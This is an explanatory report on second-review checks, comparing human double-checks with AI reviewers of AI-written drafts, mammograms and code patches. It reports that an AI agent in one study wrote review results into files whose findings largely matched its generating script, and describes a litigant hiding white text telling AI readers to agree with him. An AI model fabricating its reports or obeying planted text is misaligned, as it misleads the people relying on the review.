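| Second check | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|
| Doses on geriatric wards (Kruse) | 29% |
| Required checks in Sydney | None measurable |
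| Optional checks in Sydney | About 22% |
| Cancers missed by the first reader (Sossavi) | 38% |
| False alarms by the first reader (Sossavi) | 49% |

If the fund's colleague caught 29% to 38% of errors, he would find two or three of the eight that reach him and spend eight to eleven hours for each one he found.

Two independent screeners probably do much better than this, perhaps partly because of how they work. Neither sees the other's choices, and the team compares the two lists afterwards, so it's obvious if one person hasn't done the work. Nurses in Sydney, by contrast, usually heard the answer before they checked it. In Douglass's simulation, independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed ones did. But researchers have observed hardly any nurses making an independent check on a real ward, so its value there is unknown.

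How often the check is actually done matters just as much. If a pair completes only one item in seven, the study measures the effect of requiring a signature, and a poor result is not evidence about a thorough check. Screening leaves a recorded decision for every abstract, but a nurse can sign for a dose after only glancing at it.

The time spent checking per error prevented depends more on how common errors are than on the share that checking removes. On a geriatric ward, double-checking took an estimated 17 extra hours per 1,000 doses. At Kruse's error rates, that is about 20 hours per error prevented. The optional checks in Sydney took longer per dose, but errors there were more than a hundred times as common. If those checks took the average 6.4 minutes and caused the whole difference in errors, they took about 80 minutes per error prevented. This comparison doesn't account for how serious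 the errors were, and many of those in Sydney may have been minor.

It also matters whether the second person can look up the right answer. A nurse can compare a syringe with the prescription, but a second radiologist can't look up whether a shadow is cancer, so her disagreement is only another opinion.

The second check may not need a person when the right answer is already on record. In 12 rural American hospitals that Koyama and colleagues describe, 4 of the 12 errors reached the patient where staff scanned bar codes, compared with 9 of the 10 where staff did a double-check. These numbers are very small and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, but a scanner compares every label with the order, even on a busy shift.

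## Can another AI serve as the second reviewer?

In the pension fund example, a colleague who finds between 20% and 60% of the errors the analyst missed spends five to sixteen hours for each error they find. An AI reviewer could read the same hundred briefs for perhaps $10 to $30. Some organisations already rely on AI reviewers, like the software firm described earlier that automated most of its code review. An AI is a good substitute if it catches enough of what the first reviewer missed and if checking what it flags doesn't use up the time saved.

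No study described here has an AI check a draft that another AI wrote and a person has already corrected, which is what the fund would need. In some studies, AI systems review AI-written work with no person involved, and in others, an AI reviews human work alongside human reviewers.

### How an AI reviewer can differ from the author

When a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation, it has the same training that produced the draft, and its context still includes the original request and its earlier answers. A user can change this by opening a new session that contains only the draft, giving the reviewer different information (for instance, withholding the request), or choosing another model.

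Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested all three changes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude and three outside models then reviewed them in ten arrangements across 900 sessions. A program matched each finding to the planted errors by location and keywords. The table shows six of the arrangements.

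| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh session, draft only | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, draft only | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, draft only | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, draft only | 24% | 34% |

A fresh session made little difference by itself. Song ranked the arrangements by F1, a score that combines the two columns, and the fresh session's lead of 1.5 points over the same conversation could easily be chance. Only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse. But Claude was instructed in that pass to concentrate on parts it hadn't flagged before, so a low score for that pass alone doesn't show that the second look was useless.

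Withholding the request seemed to help the two Gemini models slightly and GPT-5.4 not at all, but Song didn't test these differences, and their size depends on how one scores failed sessions. Changing the model made the largest difference. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer than Claude. But GPT-5.4's F1 score was not significantly higher than a fresh Claude session's.

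### What a different model adds

A second reviewer that finds different errors can help even if it is no better than the first. In the run that Song used for the main comparison, one fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding another Claude session caught 8 of the 94 missed errors (9%), for a total of 64 (42.7%), while adding GPT-5.4 instead caught 29 (31%), for a total of 85 (56.7%). The 14-point difference between the two totals has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22 points.

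Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. It found 43% of all the errors in that run, while the other two Claude sessions found 25% and 19%. But on the errors Claude had missed, GPT-5.4's detection rate was nearly three-quarters of its usual rate, while the second Claude session's was less than half of its own, which suggests that using a different model also helped.

A more direct test gives less support to mixing models. In the 29 pieces where no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors, while one review by each model found 82. The difference of 4.1 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Song's experiment therefore doesn't show whether a team should pay for a different model or use the best one twice.

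Other comparisons in the experiment suggest that different models miss partly different errors. When two sessions of the same model reviewed the work, both found 52% to 62% of the errors that either found. For Claude and an outside model, the overlap was 37% to 46%. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude, but on code a fresh Claude session scored highest. A third model added only two errors to the 85.

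The records of the Claude reviews are a serious weakness. An AI agent ran those 360 sessions and copied the results into files without keeping the raw output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run, 92% of the finding descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the files, so Song couldn't confirm that they came from real reviews. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed calls to outside models, and treats the other Claude records as unverified, including those used in the comparison of 56.7% with 42.7%.

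Those two percentages are also the highest for each kind of pair. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair, though the pairs reuse the same few sessions. The scoring may have been unfair to Claude because the answer key was in Korean and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the main run in English. When Song recalculated the comparison with public data from another benchmark, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The result is plausible, but someone should repeat the experiment with better records before a team relies on the size of the gain.

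### Errors that models share

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this in more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. According to Song's summary, when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched only a third of the time.

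Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A better reviewer may therefore catch more errors in general but have less of an advantage on errors made by a similarly capable author. Multiple-choice tests measure whether models give the same wrong answer, which isn't quite the same as overlooking the same mistake in a document. Still, if two models accept the fund's $4.7 billion revenue figure, the second model's agreement is weaker evidence than its general accuracy would suggest.

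In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, then ran the papers through two commercial review tools and models from three developers. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and a tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model again revealed no further errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

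The models were far from independent, although Litvak calls them surprisingly uncorrelated. If the best-scoring GPT, Claude and Gemini models and the two commercial tools had missed errors independently, all five would have missed only about two of the 100. Even with every system's findings pooled, seven errors went undetected.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, which left open the possibility that the researchers had tried several analyses and published the one that worked. No system raised that possibility. Panko's spreadsheet experiments showed that people overlook omissions too, so an AI reviewer may miss the same kind of error as the person it is supposed to back up.

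Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it caught. The eleven configurations on his leaderboard made 3,641 between them, including repeats, or 39 for each of the 93 errors. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the papers presumably had flaws of their own, but someone would have to read them to find out. He also only spot-checked the planted errors, and he used a language model to decide whether a comment matched one. Still, the best score is in line with another study he cites, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields.

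### Code that passes its tests

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an AI makes on its own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used natural errors instead, drawn from 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. Every patch had passed the benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classified 55 as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. The table shows the share of the 55 wrong patches that each one accepted.

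| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Even the best setting let nearly half of the wrong patches through. False alarms were rare, and Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each level of effort. If one patch in six is wrong, roughly the rate for this project, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches among those it accepts from 83% to 91%, at a cost of about 12 cents per review. That's a useful filter, but a team that merged everything it approved would still have errors in about one change in eleven.

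Raising an AI's effort level is like giving one reviewer more time, and it had diminishing returns for Opus. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Repeating the review wouldn't have helped much either. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time, though with so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%.

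An AI reviewer may also miss errors because of what it remembers from training. In 107 of the 270 Opus reviews, Opus seemed to rely on its memory of Django's official fix. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the others. The patches in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, and the coders who classified the reviews were, like Opus, Claude models. The problem would be smaller with a company's private code.

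It is also debatable how many of the 55 patches were wrong. The stricter tests are based on the official fix, and for 32 of the patches an AI coder judged that the original bug report didn't require what the failing test checks, so some of the acceptances counted as misses may have been right. Without those 32 patches, the sample is too small to show that high effort catches more than low effort. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every code change through an AI review, although the results are hardly favorable to it.

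### Mixed panels of people and AI

Scientific peer review takes more judgment than looking up a figure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could make up to five per paper.

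Between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often important. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human's. The other two models did about as well as the best human on this measure.

For this kind of work, one AI reviewer also added a perspective roughly as distinct as another person's. It raised 27% of the points in a given human review, while another human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had made, and 82% of those were correct.

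AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more with one another. Kim and colleagues simulated panels of three by recombining the existing reviews of 53 papers. Their main measure was the number of useful criticisms that only one panel member made. The middle column below is the total minus the criticisms that failed the rating.

| Panel | All criticisms per paper | Useful criticisms, counting repeats | Useful criticisms made by one member only |
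|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 people, 1 AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 person, 2 AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one of the three human reviewers with an AI did not lower the main measure, and authors had fewer weak criticisms to read. Replacing two lowered it slightly, though that drop could be due to chance, and replacing all three lowered it by more than half.

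This measure probably exaggerates the loss, because it leaves out any criticism that more than one member makes. If all three AIs notice the same fatal flaw, the panel has reported it, but it adds nothing to the last column. Counting repeats, the all-AI panel delivered 7.5 useful criticisms, despite its limit of five per reviewer, against 11.2 for the panel of people. But on that count, replacing even the first person with an AI slightly reduces the total. A panel of AIs is narrower than a panel of people on either count.

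The scientists' most common complaint was that an AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. One AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis, but physicists at CERN keep such material within the collaboration and nobody expects them to release it. In 37 comments, scientists objected that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. But AI reviewers did read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes too long.

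Using an AI to filter criticisms was riskier than using one to add them. When GPT-5.4 removed the criticisms it rated as weak from the three human reviews, the number of useful criticisms made by only one reviewer fell from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper.

### An AI as the second reader of mammograms

The largest test of an AI as second reviewer comes from breast screening. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two centres in London. It compared each mammogram's two original human readers with a pair made up of the original first reader and an AI. When a case needed arbitration, two specialists from a group of 22 looked at it together and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

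After arbitration, the pair with the AI found 49.2% of the cancers and the two people found 48.0%. These percentages look low because the total includes every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, many of which were missed at the screening or not yet visible. Among women without cancer, the pair with the AI correctly passed 96.8% and the two people 96.5%. Both results met the study's non-inferiority test, which allowed the pair with the AI to be at most five percentage points worse. The confidence interval for the difference in cancers found runs from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, so a large loss is unlikely.

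Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings, or cut it by 46% after allowing for the women whose images the AI couldn't process. But the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a human second reader had, so arbitration increased.

| | Arbitrations with two people | Arbitrations with the AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

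The centres differ because of their arbitration rules. Centre 1 sends a case to arbitration only when the readers disagree, so the AI's extra recalls had their full effect there. Centre 2 reviews every recall, even when both readers agree, and already had a heavy workload.

Warren and colleagues estimate that if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, reading time would still fall by 36% at Centre 1 and 44% at Centre 2. These percentages seem to omit the time already spent on arbitration from the total. Including it reduces the saving to about a third at both centres, which is still large. An arbitration at Centre 1 would have to take about 18 times as long as a reading before the saving disappeared. However, arbitration may need more senior staff, who could be harder to find than readers.

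Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Of the 371 cancers that were found only after the screening, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124, while the two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 of the 124 and 21 of the 51 were still flagged. In total, the specialists overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman who had cancer or was later diagnosed with it.

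Not all of these were clear mistakes by the specialists. The location of the cancer was known in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI was right that the woman had cancer but marked the wrong place, which gave the specialists no good reason to agree. In another 20, it marked both the cancer and healthy areas. It marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. The specialists could also compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI didn't do, and seeing no change since the last screening may have reassured them.

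The specialists were also looking for rare cases, since about 93% of the arbitrations concerned women without cancer. They correctly cleared 2,307 of the AI's false alarms but dismissed 93 cancers, a ratio of about 25 to 1. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score or explanation, so the specialists had little to help them tell the cancers from the false alarms. The radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' smaller study also dismissed some of an AI's correct findings.

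Google made the AI, set its recall threshold using 10,000 earlier cases from each centre, and trained the specialists to interpret it. Several authors work at Google, though Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the study. A hospital that installs the tool with less help might not get the same results. The study also reused the first readers' old decisions, so it can't show whether people would read more or less carefully if they knew an AI would read after them.

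### What an AI can take over

The AI's fee is trivial in the studies that report one, except for Refine.ink, a commercial tool that cost Litvak about $50 per paper. Paying people to go through its findings can cost far more. If the fund replaced the colleague with an AI that caught 31% of the errors the analyst missed, as GPT-5.4 did with Claude's, the AI would catch two or three of the eight.

If the AI only accepts or rejects each brief, and rejects sound ones as rarely as Opus rejected correct patches, it would flag about five of the 92 sound briefs. Checking every flagged brief for 15 minutes would take about two hours, which is less than an hour per error caught. But if the AI lists everything that might be wrong, the fund could lose more time than it saves. The outside models in Song's experiment made nearly four comments per draft that matched no planted error. At that rate, the hundred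 briefs would produce about 380 such comments, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 63 hours, or about 25 hours per error caught. A one-page brief would probably attract fewer comments, and some would point to real errors, but the colleague's whole review took only 25 hours.

The AI can therefore do the colleague's routine work of comparing figures with filings well, where a person can settle each flag by looking at one line. It can also be one of several reviewers on a panel that gives opinions, as in peer review. But it can't settle disagreements between itself and the analyst, and the fund will probably have more of those than it had with two people.

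The fund would also still need someone who knows what investors expect such a brief to contain. If the draft omits the pending lawsuit, every figure in it can still match the filings, and both the analyst and the AI may pass it. The colleague could use some of the time no longer spent on figures to read the notes to the accounts and look for omissions.

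## How should a second review be run?

Even if the fund has an AI compare the figures and asks the colleague to look for omissions, it still has to choose what he sees first, what he writes down, and who decides when he and the analyst disagree.

### Choosing the reviewer

Airports have unusually good data on how much reviewers differ. Their software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 of these images, seen by 1,482 screeners at a European airport. Screeners caught slightly more weapons in a quiet back room than beside the conveyor belt, and slightly fewer as a session went on. Both effects were small compared with the differences between screeners. In a four-month field study, *Time on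 task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) attributed 9.9% of the variation in detection to differences between screeners, and 1.8% to session length, workload, date and time of day combined.

Expertise seems to matter most for errors that take interpretation to find. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, asked medical physicists and trainees to find errors planted in software-generated radiotherapy plans. In one plan, the dose didn't properly cover the area that needed treatment. Half of the physicists noticed this without a checklist, and all did with one. None of the trainees noticed it without the checklist, and one in six did with it. But both groups were good at spotting a misplaced reference point, which the software's report displayed clearly. A junior colleague may therefore be good enough for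 looking up figures but not for deciding what is missing from the brief.

None of these studies varied how similar the reviewer's background was to the author's. The risk of shared blind spots is a reason to choose someone who trained elsewhere, provided they can quickly learn what the brief is for.

### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy for anchoring is to make the reviewer commit to her own answer before she sees the draft's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors use similar steps, such as pausing to rule out another diagnosis.

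Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of forcing people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The three methods made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

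| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, the share of people who got the ingredient right despite a wrong suggestion more than tripled, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve the overall score. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, which cancelled most of the gain. A reviewer who can look up the answer should lose less accuracy in these cases, because she can confirm a correct figure instead of relying on her own guess. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works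 better than a simple delay.

Users do dislike forcing, but it is easy to overstate how much. Average ratings hardly differed: on a five-point scale, willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing versions significantly more complex. The abstract says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but this is based on a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong.

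Later work on longer documents is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. According to the abstract, identifying assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". It reduced overreliance more than the what-if question did, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the control group.

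In a second analysis in the same paper, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. That analysis also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so its outcome may have been coded backwards. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence that asking forcing questions works better than asking none. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, although it had the highest rate of missed errors, so a team shouldn't choose between such questions based on reviewers' preferences.

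A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer has to redo the whole task when it is a judgment such as a diagnosis, but checking a figure this way adds almost no work. The colleague opens the filing, writes down the revenue, and only then reads the brief. He has to look up the number anyway, and this order keeps him from glancing at the brief's $4.7 billion and misremembering the filing as agreeing.

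### Sources and changes beside the draft

A reviewer needs something outside the draft to check it against. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece by Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes a lawsuit in which one side filed AI-generated court transcripts. The transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who hadn't produced or certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the named transcriber. Reading the false transcripts more carefully would probably not have exposed them.

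A reviewer should be able to see each source next to the claim it supports, open at the right page. This saves her from searching, but it helps only if she reads the source. In the skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one.

Explanations written by the AI are a poor substitute for sources. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, including more detailed advice and explanations in words. Across these versions, each one-point rise in the percentage of correct advice people accepted came with a 0.88-point drop in the percentage of wrong advice they rejected. The drop would have been one point if people had simply agreed more often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Agreeing more often still raises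 overall accuracy when the AI is usually right, so a team that measures only accuracy could mistake more agreement for better checking.

The second reviewer should also see what the first reviewer changed, because a correction can introduce an error. But if she sees the changes at the start, her check is no longer independent. So she should read a clean copy first and see the changes afterwards.

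A file can also contain text that a person can't see. In another case that Hopkins describes, a man representing himself hid tiny white text in his court filings, mostly telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide the filing, so the hidden text had no effect. A team that feeds outside documents to an AI should give the reviewer the extracted text as well as the page.

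### What the reviewer writes down

A signature shows only that somebody was there, so a useful record has to show what the reviewer looked at and what she found. A checklist is the simplest way to get such a record.

The radiotherapy study gives the best evidence for checklists on automated work, though it is small. Eight physicists at one hospital each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained a planted error. They found 27 of the 40 errors, or 68%. After two weeks, they reviewed ten different plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40, or 88% (p = 0.02). They reported that the checklist didn't lengthen their reviews.

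All eight worked without the checklist first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Most complained about the list's length, and the researchers cut it to 18 items before testing it on 14 trainees, this time randomly assigned to work with or without it. The eight trainees without the list found 21 of 40 errors (53%), and the six with it found 21 of 30 (70%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The groups were uneven because several people in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The reported average of 2.9 errors found per trainee without the list also doesn't match the count, since 21 errors among eight people is 2.6 each.

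The researchers built the checklist from an analysis of how this software could fail, and took the planted errors in the first study from the same analysis. The results therefore show that people find more of the errors a checklist is designed to catch, but not whether a list helps or distracts them with kinds of error nobody expected. A form should also leave room for whatever the list doesn't cover.

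The form should offer an answer besides right and wrong, such as "could not verify", though people may be reluctant to use it. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of questions people declined to judge fell by 30 percentage points when they had AI advice. The share they got right also fell, by 17 points when nothing was at stake and 11 points when something was, presumably because much of the advice was wrong. A form can get around some of this reluctance by asking for the page where the reviewer found each figure. If she gives no page, the figure counts as unverified, whatever else she ticked.

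The record should also identify the version that the reviewer approved. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented cases in an AI's draft and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft was filed anyway. A system that released only the approved file would have prevented this, whereas more checking would not have.

### Settling disagreements

In a procedure from Glasgow for appraising risk of bias (how far flaws in a study's design may have distorted its result), a person and an AI appraise each study separately. Someone then compares the two appraisals, and a person makes the final decision. The person can't anchor on the AI's answer while forming her own, and the comparison shows exactly where the two differ. A person still has to appraise every study in full, so the AI improves the check without saving the first reviewer any time.

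The final decision is the weak point. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing versions, people also answered on their own before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. Across the forcing versions, people still followed about half of the AI's wrong suggestions. If the person who made the first appraisal also makes the final decision, she may defer to the AI without a good reason or defend her own answer because it is hers. Having a third person decide avoids both problems but takes more staff time, and that person can also be wrong, as were the specialists who overruled an AI's correct cancer findings.

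Most of the difficulty in verification goes away if nobody may change or defend a figure without pointing to the page that settles it. A third person then has to decide only the questions that no page settles. She should record each decision as a rule so that the same question doesn't come up again with the next brief.

### Planting errors on purpose

A team can measure its own reviewers' detection rates by planting errors, as researchers do. At airports, screeners also learn at once whether they caught or missed a planted weapon, which is feedback they would otherwise almost never get. In the European Union, a screener whose score falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

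Planted targets can also help people find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this on students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the researchers added 50 trials with a planted target and feedback to 150 ordinary trials. Detection on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at letters resembling the targets planted most often, but didn't inspect more letters before giving up.

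That explains why, in another experiment where students looked for both Ts and Os, planting only one letter didn't improve detection of the other at all. If the fund plants only wrong figures, it may train its reviewers to look for wrong figures without helping them notice the missing lawsuit. These experiments also used many planted targets, with one in a quarter of everything the students saw. None of the airport studies described here compared the detection of real weapons with and without planted ones, so the benefit outside the laboratory is plausible but unproven.

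Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted weapons from their own airport. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% of the airport's planted images look unrealistic, either because of a visible flaw, such as a weapon that passes through the heel of a shoe, or because the weapon is somewhere no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted weapons, but if some are easy to recognise as fakes, that figure overstates how well they would find real ones. A screener who learns to look for the flaws could even get worse at finding real weapons while her score improves.

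The equivalent in a document would be a number that is absurdly large or in a different typeface. Copies of real AI errors that earlier reviewers missed would be more convincing.

A score based on few planted errors is imprecise. If the colleague finds 14 of 20, his rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Airports usually assess screeners only after they have seen at least 20 planted images in six months. A sample of 20 is enough to notice someone who is barely looking, but not to rank two competent people.

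Finally, someone has to remove the planted errors. In Buser and colleagues' study, staff rescreened every bag that had contained a planted image, since the fake may have drawn the screener's attention away from the rest of the bag. A brief with a planted error needs to be checked again for the same reason.

### How much at one sitting?

European rules require airport security screeners to stop or change tasks after viewing X-ray images for 20 minutes. An airport security expert told Buser and colleagues that the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watch for a simple signal, rather than from studies of baggage screening. To test the limit, the researchers let 22 screeners work for up to an hour. Detection rates held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time at high workloads, because the screeners sped up. Screeners could stop when they felt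 tired and averaged 35 minutes per session, so the results for the full hour may come from people who were still fresh.

Buser and colleagues describe an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it didn't fall at a slower pace.

Reviewing a brief for 15 minutes is different work from checking a suitcase for ten seconds, so these times don't apply to reviewing briefs. But the results do suggest that a quota can do more damage than a long session. They also suggest that a reviewer getting faster as the day goes on is a warning sign, and one that takes no effort to track.

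### The filings brief, step by step

Given these choices, the fund could review a brief as follows. The times are guesses, chosen to fit the 15 minutes the colleague already spends.

1. The analyst looks up all ten figures and saves her corrected brief as version 2, keeping the AI's draft as version 1.
2. An AI from another developer compares version 2 with the filings in a new session, without her notes. It lists each figure that doesn't match, with the page.
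3. The colleague receives the original request, the filings and the fund's written rules, such as whether debt includes leases. He doesn't have the brief yet. He reads the notes to the accounts and writes down what the brief must mention, then enters revenue, profit and debt on the form with their page numbers. This takes about nine minutes.
4. He opens a clean copy of version 2, knowing that an AI wrote the first draft, since second readers of mammograms did better when they knew who had read first. He compares it with his notes and marks each item as matching, different or unverified. This takes four minutes.
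5. He then sees the analyst's changes and the AI's list, and spends the last two minutes checking anything new against the filings.
6. If he and the analyst disagree, the one who can point to the page is right. If no page settles the question, a senior colleague who hasn't worked on the brief decides and adds the decision to the written rules.
7. The analyst makes the corrections and saves version 3. The colleague approves it by number, and the committee's copy comes directly from that file.

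For 20 of the hundred briefs, someone else plants an error in the colleague's copy before step 4. In ten, she changes one of the three figures he looks up, and in the other ten, she deletes something that matters according to the notes to the accounts. He reads about the planted error on the form as soon as he finishes step 4, then goes over a clean copy of that brief before continuing. Each error takes five minutes to prepare and each clean copy takes five minutes to go over, which adds a little over three hours to the 25 he already spends.

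Settling disagreements takes more time. If he and the AI raise 20 between them and each takes ten minutes to settle, that adds about three hours. The fund shouldn't try to recover the time by setting him a daily target. It could instead track how long he spends on each brief and, if one late in the afternoon takes him six minutes instead of 15, leave the rest for the morning.

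## How much checking does a task deserve, given its stakes?

The procedure above gives every brief 15 minutes of the colleague's time, even if the committee will only skim it. The right amount depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how long an error takes to find, and how much damage an undetected error does. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo combines these factors in a model that measures everything in minutes of work.

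### The break-even error rate

The model comes from search theory, which grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. B. O. Koopman, who developed much of the theory, assumed that someone who searches steadily, with no better idea of where the target is, finds it within *V* minutes with probability 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*). Here the target is an error in an AI's draft. An earlier section used the same rule to compare one reviewer with two.

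Suppose that a share *q* of drafts contain one error that matters. Finding it takes *k* minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and letting it escape costs *c* minutes, which are the stakes. If *s* is the chance that *V* minutes of checking will find an error that is there, the expected cost of a draft is

*V* + *q* × *s* × *R* + *q* × (1 − *s*) × *c*.

Each error the reviewer finds saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the start, a minute of checking has a chance of about *q*/*k* of finding one, so on average it saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes. If that is less than one minute, checking costs more than it saves. The break-even error rate is therefore

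*k*/(*c* − *R*).

Above that rate, each further minute saves less than the one before, because it becomes less likely that the draft still contains an error. The reviewer should stop when the next minute would save only a minute, which happens after

*V* = *k* × ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/*k*).

If *k* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, an escaped error takes ten hours to fix, and the break-even error rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. If the AI gets 5% of drafts wrong, checking at first saves 5.9 minutes for each minute spent, and the best checking time is 5 × ln 5.9, or 8.9 minutes. The reviewer then finds 83% of the errors, and the average time spent checking and fixing each draft falls from 30 minutes to 14.4.

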